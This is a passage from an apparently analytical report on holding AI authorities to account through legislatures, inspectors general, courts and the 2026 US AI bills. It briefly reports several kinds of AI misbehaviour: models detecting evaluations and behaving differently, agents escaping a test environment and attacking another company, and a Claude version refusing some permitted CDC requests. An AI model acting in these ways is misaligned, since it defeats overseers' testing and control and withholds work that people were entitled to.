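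Bovens gives accountability three main purposes, which roughly match the three worries about a central authority. Accountability lets elected representatives influence what officials try to achieve, discourages abuse of power, and helps government learn from its mistakes. These purposes can conflict. For instance, strict controls against corruption can make an agency so focused on procedure that it learns less from its mistakes.

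Even a forum that wants the right things will correct only some mistakes. Suppose it hears about 80 per cent of an agency's serious errors, asks the right questions about half of those, and gets half of the errors it questions corrected. It then corrects 20 per cent of all serious errors. Telling it about every error would raise the figure only to 25 per cent, whereas getting every error it questioned corrected would raise it to 40 per cent. More disclosure therefore does little to help a forum that lacks the skill to ask good questions or the power to act on the answers.

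### Secrecy about dangerous capabilities

An AI authority has good reasons to keep some details of dangerous models from the public, but accountability requires only that the information reach the forum that holds the authority to account. Legislators or inspectors with security clearance could read a full report while the public learned much less.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting governments classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence, and requiring a stated reason and time limit for anything withheld. An agency could announce that it had restricted a model, and name the official responsible, the law it relied on and the date the restriction would end, without giving an attacker much help.

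The American government's review of frontier models in 2026 met these conditions only in part. Information was the weakest point, because officials kept the framework and their testers' findings secret. Questioning worked somewhat better. An under secretary testified in public, but important questions remained unanswered. Congress could impose consequences by changing the law or withholding money, but only if a majority agreed. Voters could also punish the president's party, though they would be judging everything else it had done as well.

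### Overseers who know less than the people they oversee

Officials usually know less about a model than its developer does, and legislators usually know less about AI than officials do. So a forum may not understand the documents it receives.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applied Bovens's conditions to six arrangements. The accountability ratings, with the main reasons, were:

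| Arrangement | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| American regulation of AI medical devices | Strong | Public reviews, hearings and power to recall devices |
| International nuclear inspections | Strong | Physical measurements and a board that can refer breaches to the UN Security Council |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Adequate | Published reports and questions from Parliament, but no right of access to models |
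| The EU's AI Act | Strained | Heavy reliance on companies' own assessments, and slow enforcement |
| Algorithms in American criminal sentencing | Strained | Trade secrecy and no regular system for investigating errors |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | Failing | Companies set the standards and judge themselves |

One analyst made all the ratings in April 2026, before the European Commission gained its enforcement powers. The ratings also combine how well a regulator holds others to account with how well it is held to account itself. The medical-device regulator, for example, scores well partly because manufacturers must answer to it, which does not show that the regulator answers to anyone. Nuclear inspection has a strong rating, although Rost acknowledges that consequences for Iran took decades to arrive.

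Rost's more important claim is that disclosure works less well as AI becomes more capable. A sentencing algorithm is a simple statistical model, so if a court forced its owner to disclose it, an expert could check it. Frontier models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, with about 80 per cent accuracy in one study Rost cites, and behave differently as a result. Even an evaluator with full access to such a model may not learn what it will do in ordinary use. Testing a model is also less conclusive than counting centrifuges in a nuclear inspection, because the model may have a dangerous ability that the test failed to find.

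This makes a model's developer much harder to hold to account than an official. Legislators don't need to understand a neural network to ask whether officials followed their own criteria, overruled their own scientists, or made forecasts that turned out wrong. Rost notes that a regulator also doesn't have to understand a system's internal workings to order a shutdown. But legislators who know little about AI can't easily tell whether the criteria were sensible.

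They need experts of their own for that. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whom Rost discusses, suggested that non-experts can judge experts by how well they argue against rivals, whether other experts agree with them, how accurate they have been, and whether they have conflicts of interest. These tests work only moderately well in AI, where experts disagree about the largest risks and many of the best-informed people have worked for the companies.

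### Public records of who can stop a model

Outsiders also need to know which official to question. This can be difficult because a decision may pass through several committees, and the people who shaped it may have left before it goes wrong. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can blame the whole organisation, its head, or any member it chooses. Judging each person by what they did is fairest, but outsiders can rarely find out who did what.

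Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written record of each important decision about a frontier system, made before anyone acts on the decision. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. Someone would later add the outcome. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary that named the person responsible but protected the critics. Each developer would also publish a map showing who can stop training or a release, and who can override them. If nobody had ever used or tested a power to stop a model, the developer would have to say so.

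In these records, developers would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it, because an explanation may come too late to be useful. When OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in 2026, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. An outside forum would probably have taken longer to understand it.

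Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record makes people answerable, but that accountability also needs someone who can act on what the record reveals. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. They support their design with fifty older practices, from football referees to flight recorders, which illustrate the idea but cannot show that it would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

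The proposal is aimed mainly at companies, which could start publishing without waiting for a law, but it also covers governments that use frontier systems. It would work equally well for an authority that licenses models. But officials who benefit from vagueness are unlikely to publish records voluntarily, so a legislature would probably have to require them. Someone would also need access to the original files, because officials could settle a matter by phone and write a more respectable account afterwards.

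## Oversight by legislatures, inspectors and auditors

An overseer with a legal right to the original files can check officials' later accounts against them. In the United States, committees of Congress, inspectors general and auditors all have some right of this kind, and a special court reviews requests for secret surveillance. These bodies differ in what they can demand and in what they can do when the response is inadequate.

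### What each overseer can do

A congressional committee can hold hearings and issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Congress also sets agencies' budgets, and the Senate must confirm most senior appointees, so officials have good reason to keep the committees content. But a majority must want to use these powers, and members of the president's own party often don't. Enforcement can also take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021, after the president he had worked for had left office.

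Committees rely heavily on other people's expertise. Congress used to have an Office of Technology Assessment with its own scientists, but stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has since built up a science and technology team. The president cannot dismiss the head of the GAO, who serves a fifteen-year term.

An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) outlines the powers a 1978 law gives these officials. They can read the agency's records, subpoena information and investigate complaints from whistleblowers. They cannot punish anyone or reverse a decision, so they depend on publishing their findings and referring suspected crimes to prosecutors. The defence secretary can stop an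 inspector's investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so this power could cover investigations of the NSA's decisions about which AI models need review.

Independent auditors see only what a law or contract lets them see. Their opinion matters only if a regulator, investor or customer acts on it. Like credit-rating agencies, they usually get their fees from the organisation they judge. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning more from advising Enron than from auditing it.

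### The surveillance court's approval figures

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to review requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The chief justice chooses its eleven judges from the ordinary federal courts. The judges normally hear only from the government, and they can refuse a request or require changes to it.

From 1979 to 2012 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received nearly 34,000 applications and refused about a dozen. Critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in letters to the Senate in 2013 that these figures covered only final applications. The court's staff read a draft first, and the government often changed or abandoned an application after learning that a judge was likely to refuse it. Walton reported that over three months of that year, the court's questions had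 led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of cases.

The Administrative Office of the US Courts now publishes fuller figures. For 2017 they were:

| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 1,147 | 71% |
| Granted with changes | 391 | 24% |
| Refused in part | 50 | 3% |
| Refused in full | 26 | 2% |

The court approved at least part of 98 per cent of the applications, and it changed or refused 29 per cent of them. Someone who thinks the court is lax can cite the first figure and a defender can cite the second, but neither shows whether the approved applications deserved approval. The approval rate would be high if careful government lawyers dropped weak cases, but also if judges believed whatever they read.

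### What the inspector general found in the files

The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, provided better evidence by checking applications against the records behind them. He began with four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, all of which the court had approved. In December 2019 Horowitz reported 17 significant errors and omissions in them. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had given another American agency information about his contacts with Russians. An FBI lawyer had altered an email on this point and later pleaded guilty to a crime for it.

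Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, but he found the FBI's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. His staff had spent nearly two years examining more than a million documents and interviewing over a hundred people.

Horowitz then tested whether the Page case was unusual. In March 2020 he reported on 29 other applications, each of which should have had a file supporting every factual claim. The FBI couldn't find the file for four of them. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or unsupported claims, about twenty each on average. The Justice Department later judged only a few of these errors material. Horowitz had not chosen the sample at random, so it doesn't give a reliable error rate for all applications, but problems in all 25 are unlikely to be due to chance.

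The judges saw what the FBI wrote and not the files, so they had not necessarily been careless. A secret tribunal for AI models would have the same problem if it read a summary of the safety tests and nobody compared the summary with the test logs.

An inspector can make this comparison with a fairly small staff. If an authority got 10 per cent of its decisions seriously wrong, a random sample of 30 files would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. The inspector would still have to recognise the mistake, which is harder in a file about a neural network than in one about a man's contacts with Russians.

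The court has imposed consequences after learning of a breach. In 2009 the government admitted that the NSA had been searching Americans' phone records in ways the court had forbidden. The agency checked a list of about 17,800 phone numbers daily, and only about 1,900 of them met the required standard. For several months the judges made the NSA seek approval for individual searches. However, the breach had gone on for more than two years, and the judges found out only because the government told them.

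Legislators can have the opposite problem of knowing something they cannot use. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so. The public learned the truth three months later, when a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked classified documents. A committee overseeing AI would therefore need a workable way to publish findings over the executive's objections, as well as security clearances.

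### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946 with nine senators and nine members of the House, had access to nearly everything about the agency it oversaw. The law required that agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both the weapons programme and civilian nuclear power, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee's staff could read secret documents. Unlike other joint committees, it could also send bills to both chambers, so it had a large say in the commission's powers and money.

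It sometimes used this strength to make the commission more careful and open. In 1956 the commission allowed a company to start building an experimental reactor near Detroit despite its safety advisers' doubts, and kept their report secret. The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson, objected. The following year Congress required the commission to publish such reports and to hold public hearings on reactor licences.

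But the committee also wanted more nuclear technology, often more than the commission did. Its members pressed for the hydrogen bomb and nuclear submarines, and its Democrats tried to make the government build power reactors faster than President Eisenhower wanted. The 1957 law that opened up the safety reports also limited how much nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident. Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal argued in their 1963 book *Government of the Atom* that the committee had become so involved in running the programme that it combined legislative and executive power.

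The committee's oversight failed even though its members knew a great deal about nuclear energy. Many had sought seats because they believed in nuclear energy or because their states had nuclear laboratories. They also controlled nearly all nuclear legislation, so sceptics elsewhere in Congress had little chance of getting a bill heard. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees.

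A joint committee on AI would let members build up expertise and give the authority one place to send its secrets. But it might attract members from states with large AI companies and data centres. Congress could reduce this danger by limiting how long members serve and by giving a second committee the same documents. The second committee would take some time and increase the risk of leaks, but the history of the atomic committee suggests it would be worth it.

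### The dismissal of inspectors general in 2025

The main weakness of inspectors general is that the president can dismiss most of the important ones. The law lets him do this for almost any reason, but he must give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed explanation. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving either. In February he dismissed the inspector general of the foreign aid agency, a day after that inspector general's office criticised the effects of his freeze on aid.

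Eight of the inspectors dismissed in January sued. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that Trump had plainly broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. She reasoned that he could give the required notice and lawfully dismiss them again a month later.

The case shows how little the law protects inspectors. Notice gives Congress a month to object but doesn't make an inspector's job secure. Senior senators from both parties asked Trump for the missing explanation, but Congress went no further. The remaining inspectors could see that a president might dismiss them at once and that they might not get their jobs back even if they won in court.

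Congress could write a stronger law that allowed dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, but it might not survive a court challenge. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the director of a consumer finance agency, ruling that the president must be able to control people who exercise executive power. The GAO is safer because it belongs to Congress. It could do much of the same work on AI if Congress gave it enough experts and a clear right to see classified test results.

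### Audit of a government AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make a single, government-run AGI project safer, without arguing for or against having one. Her proposals, which draw on interviews with AI safety and governance experts, are meant to address problems before they become disasters, whereas an ordinary inspector usually arrives afterwards.

The most powerful overseer would be a civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress to stop the project. The technical staff would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. They would do this before training a large model, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project and before giving it new permissions. The project could continue only if a large majority of the board accepted the safety case.

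Hastings-Woodhouse partly models the AI board on one that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates the nuclear board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department can reject the nuclear board's recommendations, but the AI board's decisions on technical safety would be binding. They would not bind the government on how it used AI for strategic purposes. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the two are hard to separate, since fear of a rival might make the AI board accept more risk.

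Two separate teams would sit below the board. An internal audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for ways the project's safety methods could fail. A risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each stage. In a 1983 report, America's National Research Council recommended distinguishing between measuring risk and deciding what to do about it, but advised against completely separate staff, who might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate teams here, because people who want to move ahead may underestimate the danger.

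The monitors would also estimate the total risk of continuing, because small risks add up and a board that looked at each stage alone might never be alarmed. If each of four stages carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a project that took five models through all of them would have about an 18 per cent chance of causing one.

Staff would also need a way to raise concerns that managers did not want to hear. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through a designated contact, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could misuse the power to stop training and suggests that, if this seems the greater danger, staff could be allowed to request a rapid review instead.

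These measures seem well suited to a project whose leaders want to avoid an accident. They would help much less against leaders who were abusing their power, because an internal audit team is part of the organisation it audits. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general as one way to provide the audit, since ordinary inspectors and the GAO probably lack the technical skill. One of her examples is the special inspector general for Afghanistan's reconstruction, whom Trump dismissed in January 2025. A special inspector for AI would therefore need either better protection or a way to send evidence directly to Congress, so that dismissing one person would not end the investigation.

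### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress proposed several new overseers for AI in 2026. Most would oversee private developers, and only some clauses in the proposals would let Congress oversee the officials in charge.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed proposal. It would require independent yearly audits of any frontier developer that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The largest developers' licensed verifiers would report at least every six months. Rep. Trahan's office (2026), explaining an earlier draft, argued that private organisations could adapt faster than a federal regulator.

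The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House in July, would have the Department of Homeland Security oversee companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a large AI system. These companies would need the technical means to cut off users or shut the system down, and the department could order them to do so after a serious incident. Mark Warner's Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would give the NSA early access to models and create an AI Risk Board to determine which capabilities are dangerous.

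| Bill | Access for overseers | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Auditors and verifiers see unredacted records, staff and systems | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Officials can subpoena documents and testimony, and inspect sites | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | NSA receives the model's weights and software 21 days before release | At least $100,000 a day |

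A fourth proposal, the American AI Security Act, would also rely on the NSA. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in September. Mills writes that developers would have to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, so the agency could test whether they help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. An earlier bill by Senator Josh Hawley, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), called for a federal testing programme with a wider scope, including threats to civil liberties and jobs.

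To keep its auditors honest, the FRONTIER Act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. A verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first, and must describe any limits on what it could see. But the developer still chooses and pays its overseers. Verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the main penalty for a careless verifier would be losing its licence.

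The yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. To keep developers from passing with undemanding frameworks, the bill directs a new under secretary of commerce to set minimum requirements. In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and Common Cause called for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. They argued that voluntary openness goes only as far as companies allow.

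Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were already considering something similar, which would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models. Both powers would go to the department that restricted Anthropic's models in June, which makes it more important to ask who would oversee the secretary.

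### What the bills would let Congress see

The FRONTIER Act has the strongest reporting requirements. The secretary would have to send four congressional committees a copy of any emergency order against a model within three days, with the reasons and any technical assessment. The notice would be unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex if necessary. The secretary would also report on all such orders twice a year. If these rules had applied in June 2026, by 15 June the committees would have had Lutnick's reasons for restricting Fable. Instead, four House members were still asking for his evidence on 18 June.

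The bill would also make its procedure the only lawful way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. An official who wanted to avoid the procedure could give a different reason for the restriction, such as the technology's commercial value to a foreign rival. The committees would then have to work out whether the stated reason was the real one.

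Other parts of the bill would give Congress weaker oversight. The GAO would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry, but the bill does not tell it to audit the secretary's decisions. The under secretary's yearly report on safety incidents would contain anonymised, aggregate data, so Congress could learn that five models had escaped control without learning whose they were. The secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the bill doesn't call for Senate confirmation, so senators would not get to question a nominee in public or demand promises before approving one.

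The bill also leaves out risks from the federal government's own lawful activities. That may be sensible in a law about companies, but the bill's audits would offer little protection if the government ran the most advanced AI project itself.

Congress would learn less about each order under the AI Kill Switch Act. The homeland security secretary would have to report the incident, the order and the company, but the bill sets no deadline. The secretary could also change by rule which companies and systems the law covers. A shutdown order would have to be proportionate, but the bill defines an incident broadly enough to include a system that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, even if nobody is hurt. The definition excludes structured testing, so lawyers might argue over whether it covers a model that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company, as OpenAI's did.

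Warner's AI Risk Board would give the government knowledgeable outside critics who could read classified evidence. Five government bodies would each choose at least one member, and the commerce secretary would add independent specialists and people from AI companies. Members would need top-secret clearances and would have to disclose their financial interests. However, the secretary could force a member off the board by deciding that the member should not see classified information. The bill should probably let someone else make that decision, since members might be examining tests from the secretary's own department.

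### Plans for the new Congress

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives had referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

The committees can use their existing powers sooner. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, expects the new Democratic majorities in both chambers to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine the administration's AI policy. It expects legislators to ask how the Commerce Department decides on chip exports and whether political or industry pressure affected those decisions. They are also likely to ask what model evaluations the government's testing centre is now doing, and how changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence. Other likely subjects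 are the military's use of AI and companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations towards a White House ballroom.

WilmerHale sells advice to companies that face such investigations, so it has some incentive to predict many of them. But the prediction is plausible, because a majority opposed to the president has the power to investigate and a political motive to do so. That motive could also lead members to investigate an embarrassing donation rather than a dull but important question about test methods.

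The committees could begin by subpoenaing documents that probably already exist: the secret framework for reviewing models, the centre's assessment of Fable's safeguards, and records of any tests that officials ran on competing models in June. They could ask the GAO's experts to help them judge those tests.

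## Review by courts and by results

Congress can question officials about an order, but it usually has to pass a law to cancel one. A court can cancel an order in a single case. A court must also deal with a claim from anyone who has the right to sue, whereas a committee can ignore a complaint its majority finds inconvenient.

In judicial review, judges decide whether officials acted lawfully, gave proper reasons and treated people fairly. In a review of results, an evaluator works out whether a policy achieved its aim. A policy can pass one review and fail the other, since a lawful rule may do no good and an unlawful order may prevent an attack.

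### What judges can examine

To have standing to sue an official in an American federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the official caused and the court can remedy. A developer clearly has standing if officials block its model. People who fear a model that officials have approved usually don't, because they can point only to a possible harm that they share with everyone else. The Supreme Court also held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should not normally review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. Courts are therefore much better at correcting an AI authority that is too cautious than one that is too lax.

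Judges assess a decision on the reasons officials gave when they made it, so lawyers can't defend it later with better ones. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because officials had not explained why they didn't simply require airbags.

Judges usually defer to an agency's experts on technical questions unless the experts' view is unreasonable. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Since 2024, judges have not had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law, but they still defer on scientific matters. A judge would decide independently whether using Fable over the internet counts as an export, but might accept officials' assessment of how dangerous Fable was.

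Courts can also grant interim relief, which suspends an order until they decide the case. The challenger must normally show that it is likely to win, that without suspension it would suffer harm a later judgment could not repair, and that suspension would be fair to the other side and the public. Interim relief matters a great deal for AI because a model may be obsolete by the time the court gives its final judgment.

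National security weakens all these protections. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not challenge a secret surveillance programme because they couldn't prove that the government would use it on them. Officials can also keep sensitive reasons from the public, and judges doubt their own ability to assess military risks. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar, which a lower court had imposed to protect whales, largely because admirals said the limits would harm training.

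### Export controls and the AI Act

American export-control decisions are exempt from most ordinary court review. The Export Control Reform Act exempts almost everything officials do under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that lets people challenge unreasonable agency decisions. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this exemption to Changji Esquel, a textile company that the Commerce Department had accused of using forced labour. The company could argue only that officials had plainly exceeded their powers, which requires showing an extreme error.

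A developer can also claim that an export order violates the Constitution. But a customer such as Legion, which sued over the loss of Fable, would probably not win by showing that Lutnick's evidence was thin. It would have a better chance arguing that the 2018 Act gave him no power over access to a model, though a court might still uphold his reading of the Act if it were merely doubtful.

Developers have stronger rights against the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission must normally give a provider at least ten working days to respond before restricting its model, though it can act sooner in an emergency. The provider can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, usually within two months. The restriction stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. If the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk, the provider can also request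 a reassessment after six months.

| Decision | Chance to respond beforehand | What judges can examine |
|---|---|---|
| US export-control order | None required | Constitutional breaches and plain excess of power |
| Pentagon exclusion under a 2018 procurement law | 30 days, unless the matter is urgent | Legal power, procedure and reasons, with deference on security |
| Commission restriction on a model | Usually ten working days | Legal power, procedure, reasons and obvious technical errors |
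| Commission fine | Yes | Everything, including the amount |

But European courts can be very slow. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and Intel's challenge did not finally succeed until 2024. Ordinary citizens also have little chance of using these courts to make the Commission act against a model, because they would have to show that the Commission's decision concerned them directly and individually.

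### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has led to the fullest judicial examination so far of a government's action against an AI developer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

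On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One, first passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may do something similar. *Anthropic Challenges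 the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that companies must challenge exclusions under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to fight two cases at once.

| Date in 2026 | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic petitions for review |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin suspends the measures before her | |
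| 8 April | | Three judges refuse to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | The same three judges rule for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In both courts Anthropic argued that Hegseth had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing it for its public statements, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by denying it a fair chance to respond. It also argued that he had exceeded his legal powers and acted without good reasons.

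Lin accepted all four arguments. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might corrupt a future version, although the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it.

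On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin treated the timing as further evidence that the government's official reasons were a pretext. The government also conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled that Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, was entitled to both before the Pentagon labelled it a Chinese military company. Lin saw no principled reason to give Anthropic less. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his authority. She also rejected claims against some agencies that had taken no final action.

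The appeals court was much more deferential. When it refused interim relief in April, it compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial control over military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026) reports that nearly 150 former judges had urged the court not to defer merely because the government invoked national security.

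In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require bad intentions. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, quotes their view in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that what Anthropic did mattered, "not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop saboteurs and that, under the majority's reading, any contractor able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considered unreasonable would count as a risk.

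The different wording of the two laws partly explains the disagreement, since an American company fits the term "any person" more easily than "adversary". But the courts also disagreed about motive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

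That worry has some basis even if Anthropic can't switch Claude off remotely, because developers can train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and the Pentagon uses a different version. The incident might justify careful testing or choosing another supplier, but it is weak evidence of sabotage. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that by August Trump had told Axios he no longer considered the company a security threat.

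The litigation is unfinished. By 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's August ruling.

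### How quickly and how far courts can act

Lin's first order came 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had challenged the export controls on 12 June and a judge had acted as quickly, relief would have come on 29 June, one day before Lutnick withdrew the controls. The appeals court took 200 days to decide. By then the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude, which ran from early March, had passed.

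Winning in one court was also not enough. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that a week after Lin's August ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk. The designation under the 2018 law was still in force. When an authority relies on two laws to keep a company out, the company has to win on both.

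Lin could stop the government from punishing Anthropic, but she could not make the Pentagon trust the company, and her order left officials free to choose another supplier. This seems right, since judges are poorly placed to select military software. But it means a company that depends on government contracts may give in to a threat even when it expects to win in court.

Even so, the government had to produce emails and memos in the San Francisco case, and sworn evidence showed that the main danger it had cited did not exist. Congress had not obtained comparable records about Fable. The case shows that a determined judge can learn a lot about an official's reasons if someone has the standing and money to sue and the law lets the judge examine them.

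### Constitutional limits on approval before release

A law requiring official approval for new models would raise a different free-speech question, because it would stop a release before anyone had done harm. American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it happens. Whether the First Amendment applies depends partly on which part of an AI system counts as speech.

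Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, and what people write with the model's help, but not its weights. They rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who in the 1990s challenged a rule that he needed a licence to publish encryption software. Judges agreed that source code can be speech because programmers read it to exchange ideas, but nobody reads billions of weights that way. However, developers have a reasonable reply, because the Bernstein rulings don't bind other courts and the Supreme Court said in 2011 that creating and distributing information is speech.

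Mark and Scher believe an approval system could survive even if the First Amendment applies, provided it has procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge, with the burden of proof on the censor. The Court has since required less where a permit does not depend on the message, but officials must still follow standards definite enough for a court to review their decisions.

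An AI licence based on tests for dangerous abilities would have a good chance of meeting this requirement. Lutnick's June order would look much weaker, since it had no end date and stated no criteria for getting a licence. Published criteria would therefore help a central authority in court and make it fairer to developers.

Secrecy about AI research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher expect judges to allow a ban on publishing research only if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A forecast that a paper might contribute to dangerous AI in five years would probably fail this test. They also argue that Congress would have to pass a clear law to create an approval system, because judges are reluctant to read such a large power into an old law. Ordinary rulemaking might then be too slow to keep up with AI.

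Both favour restrictions on dangerous AI, and Scher helped write the draft superintelligence treaty, so they may be somewhat optimistic about how judges would treat an approval system. No court has yet ruled on a general licensing law for AI models.

### How to find out whether a policy worked

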